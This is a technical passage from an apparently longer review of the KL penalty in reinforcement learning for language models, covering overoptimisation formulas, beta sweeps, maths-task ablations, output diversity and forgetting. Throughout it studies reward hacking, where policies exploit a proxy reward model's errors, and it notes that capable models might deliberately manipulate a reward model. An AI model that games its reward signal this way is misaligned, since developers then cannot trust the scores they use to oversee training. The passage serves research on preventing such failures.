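
a − 2b · d = 0, so d = a/(2b), KL = a²/(4b²), and the peak score is a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning it gives

a − b · ln d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1), KL = exp(2a/b − 2), and the peak score is b · exp(a/b − 1).

(One of the paper's captions gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but by the formula this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

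These formulas also show how much improvement a run loses by ending at the wrong divergence. If x is the run's final distance divided by the distance at the peak, the run achieves a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the peak improvement for reinforcement learning and x(2 − x) for best-of-n, for any a and b.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of peak improvement, reinforcement learning | Share of peak improvement, best-of-n |
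|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | below zero |

A penalty that holds a reinforcement learning run to half the ideal divergence loses only about 5% of the attainable improvement. At four times the ideal divergence, the policy has lost 39% of the improvement, and beyond 7.4 times it is worse than before training. Because overshooting does more harm, a developer who is unsure where the peak lies would do better to set β somewhat too high than too low. The figure for one quarter of the ideal divergence is the least certain, since the formula is less reliable near the starting policy.

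The position of the peak depends heavily on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, while a could stay the same for reinforcement learning. Small changes in b have large effects because the ratio a/b appears in an exponent. In an invented example where a is three times b, the peak is at 55 nats. If b falls by 10%, the peak moves to 106 nats and is 26% higher, so a penalty that suited the first reward model would be far too strong for the second.

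Policy size made much less difference, though only two sizes were tested. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and improved less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error in the reward model can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. The share of every proxy gain that is real is then fixed at the variance of the true reward divided by the total variance. If the reward and the noise have equal variances, half of each gain is real. The noise slows improvement but never reverses it, so the best β would be as small as possible. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from the proxy failing on unfamiliar text. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may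 keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) observed this failure directly. During training, they repeatedly measured how often the proxy and a gold model agreed on which of two responses from the current policy was better. As the policy drifted, agreement fell toward 50%, which is no better than guessing.

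### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Without a penalty, the policy keeps drifting from its starting point, so successive checkpoints of one run trace a curve of gold score against divergence. With a strong enough penalty, the drift levels off. The penalised runs followed the same curve as the unpenalised one, with the same gold score at a given divergence whatever the β, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early.

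Penalised runs reached a higher proxy score than unpenalised runs at the same divergence, but no higher gold reward. The penalty may discourage drift that earns no reward, which leaves more of the divergence for raising the proxy score, and the additional gains may have come from exploiting the proxy's errors. This suggests caution about the earlier finding that PPO and GRPO earn less reward than the best frontier allows, because that shortfall was in proxy reward and closing it might not improve the responses. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

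If the penalty works like early stopping, its only capability cost comes from ending at a particular divergence. The run misses some improvement if it settles before true quality peaks, but the penalty prevents damage if the run would otherwise have passed that peak. Stopping early would then achieve the same result without keeping a reference policy in memory, but the developer would have to measure true quality during training to know when to stop. Choosing a good β requires much the same measurements.

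Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default PPO settings. They also noticed that PPO's own limits on each update, which slow the drift, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why. But those limits are not a dependable substitute for the penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO kept the change between updates small even in settings where the policy went on to overoptimise once the KL coefficient was relaxed. How the penalty is applied may also matter. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it fixed.

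### Sweeps judged at the end of training

Ouyang and colleagues chose β for InstructGPT by training models with different coefficients and comparing their average scores from human labellers, who rated responses from 1 to 7. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and the researchers used 0.02 by default. They also mixed pretraining text into the updates, but this evidently did not make the KL penalty unnecessary.

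This result can be consistent with that of Gao and colleagues, who worked in the same setting and saw no benefit from the penalty beyond that of stopping early. They compared policies at equal divergence, while Ouyang and colleagues compared finished models, normally trained for 256,000 episodes. A run with β = 0 could have produced good policies partway through and still ended with a bad one. The human ratings show that the penalty helped over a run of that length, but not that it would beat an unpenalised run stopped at the right time.

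Ono and colleagues ran a more recent sweep with two open models, Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained the two models to summarise Reddit posts using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and chose the one whose summaries the gold model most often preferred to human-written ones. The best value was 0.1 for Qwen and 0.01 for Pythia, whose gold reward collapsed at 0.001.

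The best β in each case lay between zero and the largest value tested, but it differed by a factor of ten between two models of similar size on the same task, so a coefficient that works for one model is a poor guide to another. Ono and colleagues lacked the computing power to repeat the sweep for their larger models and had to choose β without one, using 0.005 for Pythia 2.8B and 0.01 for Qwen2.5 3B.

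Even the best β did not always prevent overoptimisation. In the Pythia run at 0.01, the gold reward peaked at about 100 nats and then declined. By the end of training, the gold model scored the policy's summaries above the human ones 21% of the time, compared with 16% before reinforcement learning. The results also varied by several percentage points between seeds. The sweep included no values between 0.01 and 0.1, so a finer one might have found a better β. Qwen2.5 1.5B improved much more on the same task, from 27% to 67%. On AlpacaFarm, a test of following general instructions, its win rate fell from 38% to 27% even with a tuned β. Skipping reinforcement learning would apparently have given a better model there than any of the coefficients tried.

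When β is above its best value, lowering it improves the model's responses, so the penalty has a capability cost in that range. Lowering β below its best value makes the responses worse and increases reward hacking, so even a developer interested only in capability would want a stronger penalty there. These results therefore don't fit a simple trade of capability for safety. A developer can't tell from the proxy reward which side of the best value a run is on, because the proxy reward tends to rise as β falls on both sides.

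### Changing the best value of β

The best β depends on how the rest of the training works, and improving the reward model can help more than retuning the penalty. The formula for reinforcement learning gives an idea of how much. Gao and colleagues considered splitting a run into k rounds of equal distance, with fresh human feedback and a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score becomes

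gold = d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

The extra term multiplies both the best distance and the peak score by k. With two rounds, the policy could drift to four times the divergence before its quality declined, and the maximum improvement would double. The researchers note that this scaling can't continue indefinitely as the rounds get shorter.

Ono and colleagues found a large benefit in practice, although their method differed from the one in this calculation. They retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples on the policy's own responses, to keep it accurate as the policy drifted. Pythia's final win rate rose from 21% to 58%, though the 58% comes from a single seed.

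SignCert-PO achieved a similar gain by changing how training used the reward model's scores. It finds responses that a small change to the reward model would flip between better and worse than average, and gives them less weight or reverses their effect on the policy. With β still at 0.01, Pythia's win rate rose to 60%. The KL penalty applies to all drift alike, whereas SignCert-PO is meant to block only drift that depends on unreliable scores. The penalty is still needed, since at β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

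The learning rate also matters, because it affects how far a policy drifts in a given number of steps. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* examines training that rewards randomness in the policy's output instead of penalising distance from a reference. This is equivalent to a KL penalty measured from a policy that gives every possible response equal probability. Under this objective, learning rates above 10⁻⁷ consistently made a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimise rapidly. The ordinary KL penalty was sensitive to its coefficient but gave reliable control. The comparison suggests that the penalty helps partly by anchoring the policy to a model that already writes well, not just by keeping its output varied.

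The same experiments are evidence against a universal limit on KL divergence. With the randomness bonus, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion model overoptimised severely at a similar divergence. Gao and colleagues found a related problem in comparing methods, as reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted by proxy score. Divergence can increase without affecting the reward, and a policy's behaviour can change greatly with very little increase in divergence.

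Training failures unrelated to reward hacking can also distort a sweep. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, ran several hyperparameter sweeps on models built from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The loss exploded in 37% of their PPO runs, and only 15% of the runs increased the reward. If a run with a weak penalty fails this way, even its proxy reward will be low, and the sweep will be better evidence of the training method's stability than of where the best policy lies.

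Mukobi and colleagues proposed an alternative that repeatedly samples responses, keeps the best ones and fine-tunes the model on them with an added KL term. The reward increased in 85% of these runs. The KL term lowered the reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking, which they measured by how similar the model's outputs were. Their coefficient isn't comparable with β elsewhere, because their KL term averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained policy's.

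### How far the gold model can stand in for people

A gold reward model measures overoptimisation cheaply, but its scores are also imperfect. In the riddle example, it scored an answer about potholes higher (0.55) than "A sponge" (0.48). Reward models of the same size and design tested by Ouyang and colleagues predicted the labellers' preferences only about 70% of the time. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), which has about 8 billion parameters, reached 75%. Some of this error is unavoidable because people disagree. In one comparison by Rafailov and colleagues, two human judges chose the same summary only 65% of the time.

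The gold model's mistakes probably make a weak penalty look safer than it is. Gao and colleagues note that reward models tend to be correlated. If the proxy and the gold model share an error, a policy that exploits it will score higher on both. People would notice the decline in quality sooner, so the best β for human users is probably higher than the one a gold model would select. When Ono and colleagues checked their Pythia results with two other language models as judges, the win rates changed but the ranking of the training methods stayed the same. They did not report choosing β again with the new judges.

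The models in the gold reward sweeps were also small, with at most a few billion parameters. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could. A penalty that keeps a small policy near peak gold reward might then be too weak for a much more capable policy trained against the same reward model.

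## Ablations on tasks with checkable answers

The main argument for the KL penalty is weaker when a program can check the answer. In small experiments on mathematics, a penalty with β = 0.001 barely lowered scores, while β = 0.1 lowered them by about five percentage points. A strong penalty kept correct answers more varied, but the policy solved far fewer problems on one of the tasks tested. The penalty looks most useful when the program accepts only some of the correct answers.

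A penalised run may learn more slowly, level off at a lower score, or end up able to solve a different range of problems, and a single score may not show which of these happened. Slow learning matters less to a developer who can train for longer, but more training won't raise a lower plateau. Pass@k can reveal a change in the range of solvable problems, but only if k is large.

### The first arguments for dropping the penalty

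Three papers from 2025 did much to make training without the penalty common, but only one isolated the penalty's effect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *DAPO* that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the distance need not be restricted. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, that a rule-based checker removes the concern about unfamiliar text, and that dropping the reference policy saves memory and computation. Hu and colleagues (2025) compared runs with and without the penalty for Open-Reasoner-Zero and reported that training went best without it.

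Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives the size of the loss. A checker that stays accurate removes one benefit of the penalty, but that doesn't mean the penalty does harm. The need to move far from the starting point suggests some harm, though how much depends on β and on how far the policy has to move.

### Two ablations in mathematics

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model once with a KL penalty of β = 0.001 and once without the penalty. They used Dr. GRPO on about 23,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps, or just under three passes through the data. They then tested the trained models on five benchmarks, with one answer per question. The training data contained no problems from two of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic and AIME.

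| Benchmark | Questions | Before training | β = 0.001 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 69.2% | 84.5% | 84.7% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 5,000 | 46.8% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| MATH | 3,742 | 56.9% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| NuminaMath | 2,742 | 24.6% | 33.4% | 33.6% |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 933 | 10.0% | 13.9% | 13.6% |
| Average | | 41.5% | 53.4% | 54.0% |

Removing the penalty raised the average by 0.6 points. Training without it improved the model by 12.5 points, so the penalty reduced that gain by about 5%. This may overstate the loss, since two thirds of the difference comes from GSM-Symbolic. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, the penalised model answered three more questions correctly out of 933. Differences of this size could easily come from the random seed.

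Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also tested a much stronger penalty. They trained an instruction-tuned, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, comparing plain GRPO with penalised runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.1. All runs used the same data and optimiser settings. Their list of settings gives no β for the plain run, which presumably had no penalty. They evaluated each main run at the checkpoint that did best on validation problems and reported pass@4 averaged over four benchmarks.

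The researchers wanted models whose reasoning a weaker partner could follow, so they also measured how well the starting model could predict each trained model's text. They used the average negative log-probability per token under the starting model, in nats. Lower values mean that the starting model predicts the text better.

| Training | pass@4 | Starting model's surprise per token |
|---|---|---|
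| Plain GRPO, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.56% | 0.129 |
| Plain GRPO, stopped at step 120 | 53.14% | 0.114 |
| β = 0.001 | 55.24% | 0.131 |
| β = 0.1 | 50.15% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.85% | 0.118 |

At β = 0.001 the penalty had no clear effect on accuracy or on how closely the model's writing matched the starting model's predictions. At β = 0.1 the writing matched them more closely, and pass@4 fell by 5.4 points. Each score has a standard error of a little over 2 points. If the scores were independent, the drop would be about 1.7 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The comparison should be more precise than that because the runs used the same test problems. However, these standard errors don't include variation between training runs, only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems.

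When stopped at step 120, the plain run had the same surprise per token as the run at β = 0.1 but scored 3 points higher. Gao and colleagues found that, for learned reward models, the penalty worked like stopping early. Here stopping early seems to have worked slightly better, if surprise per token is a fair measure of distance. The difference is small enough that another pair of seeds could reverse it.

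Tandem training, which Jiao and colleagues propose, kept the model close to its starting point with a much smaller loss in capability. During training, the model writes each response jointly with a frozen copy of the starting model, and a coin flip at each new word decides which of the two continues. The trained model is rewarded only if the joint response reaches the right answer, so it learns to write text the frozen copy can continue. Its pass@4 was within a point of plain GRPO's. A model can therefore stay near its starting point without losing five points, so the loss at β = 0.1 must come partly from how the KL penalty enforces closeness.

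### Why β = 0.1 costs more than the formula predicts

According to the pass/fail formula, a β of 0.1 should hardly matter for a model that already solves some of its problems, but the formula leaves out drift unrelated to correctness. Measurements by Jiao and colleagues give a rough estimate of the size of this drift.

They scored the plain GRPO model's responses under both the trained model and the starting model, and the average log-probability per token differed by 0.066 nats. They caution that this indicates the scale of the KL divergence but isn't an exact value, because they sampled the responses with settings that favour likely tokens. The difference adds up to 66 nats over a 1,000-token response, whereas moving from 1% success to 100% takes only 4.6 nats in the ideal case.

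At β = 0.1, drifting 66 nats, as the plain run did, would incur a penalty of 6.6. After GRPO rescales the rewards, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is about 2 when half the responses are right, and about 3 when one in eight is. The penalty would thus exceed the reward for being right, so a run at β = 0.1 has to drift much less. At β = 0.001 the same drift incurs a penalty of 0.066, which is small compared with the reward. These estimates match what happened in both ablations, but they are rough, because the length of 1,000 tokens is an assumption and training programs differ in how they average the penalty over tokens.

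Some of the drift was clearly incidental. The tokens that the plain GRPO model overused most were report formatting, such as headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, which does not make an answer correct. The tandem model instead overused phrases that connect reasoning steps, and its log-probability gap was less than half as large (0.030 nats per token).

But other drift does seem to matter for accuracy. Jiao and colleagues cite an analysis by Meng and colleagues (2026), which found that the gains from training can come from a small number of token positions where the trained model departs furthest from its starting model. The KL penalty doesn't distinguish useful departures from stylistic ones, such as using more bold headings. A strong penalty suppresses both, whereas a better-targeted method could in principle restrain only the stylistic ones.

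### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

Developers who drop the penalty often describe it as a ceiling, meaning that a policy tied to its starting model eventually stops improving while one trained without the penalty keeps improving. A fair test would be to train both until neither improves and then compare them. Lowering β in the penalised run once it levels off would also help. If the score then rises again, the penalty was holding it down. Resetting the reference policy, as in the ProRL project, is a similar test.

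None of the comparisons so far meets this standard. The Skywork-OR1 experiment described earlier comes closest. The penalty pulled the policy back almost to its reference, which slow learning alone would not explain, so the result is evidence of a ceiling at that β. It does not show that every β imposes a ceiling, and other projects made large gains with a penalty in place.

The penalty may have slowed the β = 0.1 run by Jiao and colleagues or capped its score. Their plain run had seen only about 3,200 problems by step 200, 8% of the training set, and was still improving between steps 120 and 200. A penalised run of similar length might have caught up with more training. The simple learner in the section on mathematics took about 30% longer to reach 90% success at β = 0.1. A delay of that size would leave the penalised run at step 200 roughly where the plain run was at step 150, with a score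 between 53% and 56%. The actual score was 50%, so the ideal objective doesn't explain the whole loss even if the penalty only caused a delay. Incidental drift could account for the rest by slowing the run further or capping its score.

At β = 0.001, the KL penalty seems unlikely to limit performance much for models and responses of this size. Han and colleagues trained for 500 steps and found a gap of only 0.6 points, with the penalised model ahead on the hardest benchmark. If the penalty had been capping performance, the gap would likely have been largest on difficult problems, where the model has the most left to learn.

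Longer training can also hurt the unpenalised run, which complicates any comparison of final scores. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on algebra problems without a penalty, using MaxRL, an algorithm that gives more weight to successes when they are rare. The model's pass@8 rose from 23% before training to 37% after 576 updates. By update 960 it had fallen to zero, and it stayed there until the run ended at update 3,072. On a graph-colouring task, pass@8 rose slightly to 70% and then dropped to 39% over the same period.

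These are single runs, and the researchers did not test whether a KL penalty would have prevented the collapse. The runs do show that training can be unstable even with a perfect checker. If an unpenalised run had been stopped at update 576, it would have looked like a success, but by update 960 almost any penalty would have looked good by comparison.

### Variety and the range of solvable problems

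In theory, a policy trained without a penalty settles on whichever correct answer was most likely at the start, while a positive β preserves some of the starting model's variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by building ModeBench, a benchmark whose checker determines whether a response is correct and which solution it contains. In the graph-colouring task, for example, two responses count as the same solution only if they assign the same colours.

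They measured variety as the probability that two correct responses to the same problem contain different solutions:

diversity = 1 − Σ q²

Here q is the share of correct responses that use a given solution, and the sum runs over all solutions. A model that splits its correct answers 60/40 between algebra and exhaustive search has a diversity of 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, and one that always uses algebra has a diversity of 0. Because the measure is computed only from correct responses, a model can't raise it just by being right more often.

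The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Dr. GRPO, using β values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They compared these runs with their own method, replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model has found and keeps training on all of them equally. A higher β preserved more diversity and lowered pass@8 on average across the three tasks where they could measure the starting model's diversity, but there were large differences between tasks. The table gives results for PantryPlan, where the model picks ingredients that meet nutritional targets, and MathIR, where it solves algebra problems and different sequences of steps count as different solutions.

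| Task | Training | Diversity | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | No penalty | 0.000 | 53% |
| PantryPlan | β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay, no penalty | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | No penalty | 0.000 | 46% |
| MathIR | β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay, no penalty | 0.039 | 81.6% |

(The pass@8 scores without a penalty are averages of two seeds.)

On PantryPlan, the strong penalty gave higher scores on both measures. But the model's diversity before training was already 0.91, so the penalised policy may have done well largely because it changed so little. Varied guesses are also likely to succeed on this task, because the answer is six binary digits, one for each ingredient, which allows only 64 possible answers. If one in five were valid, eight random guesses would include a valid one 83% of the time. A policy that always gives the same answer gains nothing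 from its other seven attempts. The high pass@8 may therefore reflect varied guessing more than skill at planning meals.

On MathIR, the same β of 0.3 cut pass@8 to less than half its unpenalised value and preserved little variety. Random guesses rarely solve algebra problems, so the policy had to learn in order to score well, and it evidently learned much less with this penalty. Choosing β from the PantryPlan results would therefore have seriously hurt performance on MathIR.

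The penalty can at best preserve the starting model's variety, while replay can add to it by keeping any solution found during training. In the graph-colouring task, none of the six values of β matched replay's combination of diversity and pass@8. Across the five ModeBench tasks, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the small model's average pass@8 by 34 percentage points and increased its diversity. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't require a loss of variety, and the KL penalty is only one way to prevent that loss.

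Varied answers are useful when the available options change. The researchers took eight of a model's answers to a problem, removed an option such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of the eight still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have at least one answer that did.

These results are weaker evidence about which problems a model can solve at all, because pass@8 allows only eight attempts and so depends heavily on the success rate of each one. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a pass@8 of 34%, although the model would almost certainly solve it at least once in a hundred attempts. Cheng and colleagues used 1,024 attempts to look for narrowing, but they did not vary β. The ablations that do vary β report pass@4, pass@8 or a single answer, so whether the penalty preserves rare abilities on reasoning tasks remains mostly untested.

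Some evidence suggests that unpenalised training narrows coverage on standard mathematics benchmarks. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared a model before and after Dr. GRPO, with 32 attempts per problem. Pass@32 fell from 87.5% to 76.7% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and from 62.8% to 54.6% on OlympiadBench. It fell slightly on MATH-500 and AIME24, but rose slightly on Minerva and AIME25. MaxRL kept pass@32 on AMC23 at 85% with no replay. Changing how the algorithm weights rare successes may therefore protect coverage without tying the policy to its starting model, though the MaxRL result comes from one seed.

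### When the check misses right answers

Some tasks have several right answers, but the program that checks them accepts only one. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents that operate websites and phone apps by clicking, typing and scrolling. Running such an agent on live software during training is expensive, so they trained on recorded demonstrations. At each step, the reward depended on whether the agent's action matched the recorded one in type, text and screen position.

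A person booking a flight can either type the destination or choose it from a list. If the demonstrator typed it, an agent that opens the list gets a low reward for a reasonable action. Training then discourages a useful skill, and the agent's score on the recorded steps can rise without the agent getting better at finishing real tasks. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability.

They argue that the KL penalty helps here, even though dropping it often helps on ordinary tasks with verifiable rewards. Their theoretical analysis and experiments both indicate that scores on recorded steps predict success on live tasks better when the policy's drift is restricted. If the scores don't predict live success, a developer can't use them to tell whether training is working. The explanation resembles the one for learned reward models. The starting model already gives some probability to valid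 actions that the demonstrator didn't choose, and the penalty limits how far training can lower that probability.

The complete GUI-Libra method raised task completion on AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, by 15.6 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 12.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Those gains also come from new reasoning data, a different form of supervised training, and a rule that gives less weight to doubtful negative rewards. The results show that a model trained with a KL penalty can improve a lot, but they don't isolate the penalty's contribution.

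A smaller result from Han and colleagues fits the same pattern. They proposed adding a second term to the correctness reward, based on how much more predictable a response becomes once the model has seen the question. This term favours concise, relevant answers but does not check whether they are correct. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this term alone, average accuracy fell from 53% to 21% and the answers shrank to about 84 tokens. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the combined reward, removing the KL penalty lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%, whereas removing it slightly raised accuracy when correctness was the only reward.

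Han and colleagues attribute the reversal to the second term dominating the combined reward. If they are right, the penalty was limiting a mild form of reward hacking. But both differences are under one point, so the reversal could be due to chance.

Evidence from agents that use tools over many steps is less favourable to the penalty. Lambert's team dropped it because it lowered the reward. Unlike in GUI-Libra, their agents earn their reward by completing the task in a live environment, so the check doesn't penalise them for choosing a different route. The penalty is therefore less useful, and the main reason to keep it is stability.

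### Seeds, learning rates and response length

The gap between β = 0.001 and no penalty is smaller than the variation that can come from the random seed. d'Aliberti and colleagues ran their unpenalised baseline on a Python programming task with two seeds. One run finished with a pass@8 of 17% and the other with 100%. A further 16 runs with various settings all finished near 17%. Comparing a single penalised run with the 100% baseline would have made the penalty look extremely harmful. Most tasks are less erratic, but a half-point difference between single runs is still very weak evidence.

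The learning rate can also affect how useful the penalty appears. When the same researchers tuned their unpenalised baseline, a lower learning rate raised pass@8 from 33% to 43% on graph colouring and from 53% to 60% on PantryPlan. It also preserved slightly more diversity. A lower learning rate slows the policy's drift, which the penalty also limits, so adding a penalty may look beneficial only because it compensates for a learning rate that is too high. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each β, which these ablations did not do.

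All the controlled comparisons that report numbers use models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models usually start with higher success rates, so in the ideal case the penalty should reduce their capability less. But their outputs may narrow at least as much. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven commercial or large open models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the three easiest levels of ModeBench. The models answered 99% of the questions correctly, but their average diversity was only 0.23. The developers' training methods differ in many ways, so the low diversity can't be attributed to the presence or absence of a KL penalty.

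Response length may be the most important difference between these experiments and the training of large reasoning models. Jiao and colleagues limited responses to 3,000 tokens and Han and colleagues to 4,096. If drift continued at 0.066 nats per token, a response of 10,000 tokens would drift about 660 nats, and the penalty at β = 0.001 would be 0.66. That is two thirds of the reward for a right answer when the algorithm doesn't rescale rewards, as in Dr. GRPO, and up to a third when it does, as in GRPO. Long responses may well drift less per token than short ones, so the actual penalty could be much lower. Still, a coefficient that is harmless for short answers could noticeably hold back a model that reasons at length, and the ablations at β = 0.001 would not have shown this effect.

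## Studies of forgetting: when the penalty protects capability

A policy that drifts far from its starting model can lose abilities that training did not target, so weakening the KL penalty can reduce capability as well as increase it. How well the penalty protects those abilities seems to depend on which prompts developers measure it on. Developers usually measure it on prompts from the new task, which has had small or inconsistent effects on forgetting. Measuring it on prompts from the old task has usually preserved a large share of what the model would otherwise have lost.

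### The alignment tax and an early repair

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) tested for an alignment tax. One method they used was a long prompt showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and they reported that such modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. Prompting can't cause forgetting because it leaves the weights unchanged, but RLHF changes them, and InstructGPT lost some of its skill at reading comprehension and translation after RLHF.

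Raising β did not fully repair these losses, even at 2, a hundred times the default that Ouyang and colleagues used. Their more successful repair, mixing in pretraining text, adds a term to the objective:

J(π) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the new term. The model continues to train on predicting ordinary text while it learns from the reward.

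The KL penalty compares the policy with its reference only on the prompts in the reinforcement learning set, which for InstructGPT were mostly requests from users. Adding pretraining text also trains the model on many subjects and formats that such requests rarely contain. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a policy can stay close to its reference on one set of prompts and still change on others. This may be why increasing the penalty coefficient β a hundredfold repaired less than adding pretraining text did, although the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

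### Drift on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that drift on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere. In each run, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one new task (mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use). Some runs used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and others used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed example answers. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming).

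Researchers trained dozens of models with GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping earlier performance. The models trained with GRPO kept nearly all of their earlier performance as they improved on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. A 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm showed the same difference when it learned to pick up a can.

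Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to run to convergence hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy version. A small network first learned to classify pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any digit label of the right parity counted as correct. The network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, for example, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

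In the toy experiment, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method produced the network. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

These fits use the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the starting model's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained policy's. In the three-response example from the first section, the partly shifted policy has a forward divergence of 0.60 nats and a usual divergence of 0.77. The policy that always answers C has a usual divergence of 2.30 nats but an infinite forward one, because it never gives two answers that the starting model often gave. Forward divergence is therefore more sensitive to abandoned behaviour. In the toy experiment the choice mattered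 little, as the usual direction explained 93% of the variation.

To test whether reducing the divergence would reduce forgetting, rather than rely on a correlation, the researchers changed the divergence directly. For each picture, they calculated which perfectly accurate distribution of labels was closest to the original network's. This "oracle" distribution removes the unacceptable labels and keeps the relative odds of the rest, so it is the toy equivalent of Dymetman's filtered model. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as that network. In the toy setting, then, the training algorithm affected forgetting only through the distribution the network learned.

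The evidence is weaker for language models. The 71% fit combines both training methods, and since GRPO caused very little forgetting, most of the variation must come from the supervised runs. The fit therefore provides little evidence about whether a KL penalty would reduce forgetting within reinforcement learning, and none of the language-model runs used one. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they have no mechanistic explanation for why larger shifts on the new task disrupt earlier knowledge.

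### On-policy data as an implicit anchor

Reinforcement learning trains on on-policy data, which are responses generated by the current policy. Each update reweights responses that are already likely under that policy, which tends to keep it near its starting point even without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods. Two used on-policy data and two used fixed data, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with less divergence and less forgetting than the fixed-data methods, so learning from wrong answers did not explain the difference.

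They also prove that, under certain conditions, training on a pass/fail reward leads to the always-correct policy nearest to the starting one. This seems to contradict Rad and colleagues, who found that unpenalised GRPO collapses onto the correct strategy that was most likely at the start. The results probably differ because the proof assumes that each round of training fits the policy's current correct answers completely, or nearly so, whereas Rad and colleagues analyse gradual updates. Real training is also gradual, so on-policy data probably limits drift without leading to the nearest always-correct policy.

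In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the KL penalty accounts for the low forgetting. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on following instructions, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average change on the other tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. On Countdown, GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by 60.4 points and its average elsewhere by half a point. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger Llama raised accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the average elsewhere by 36.4.

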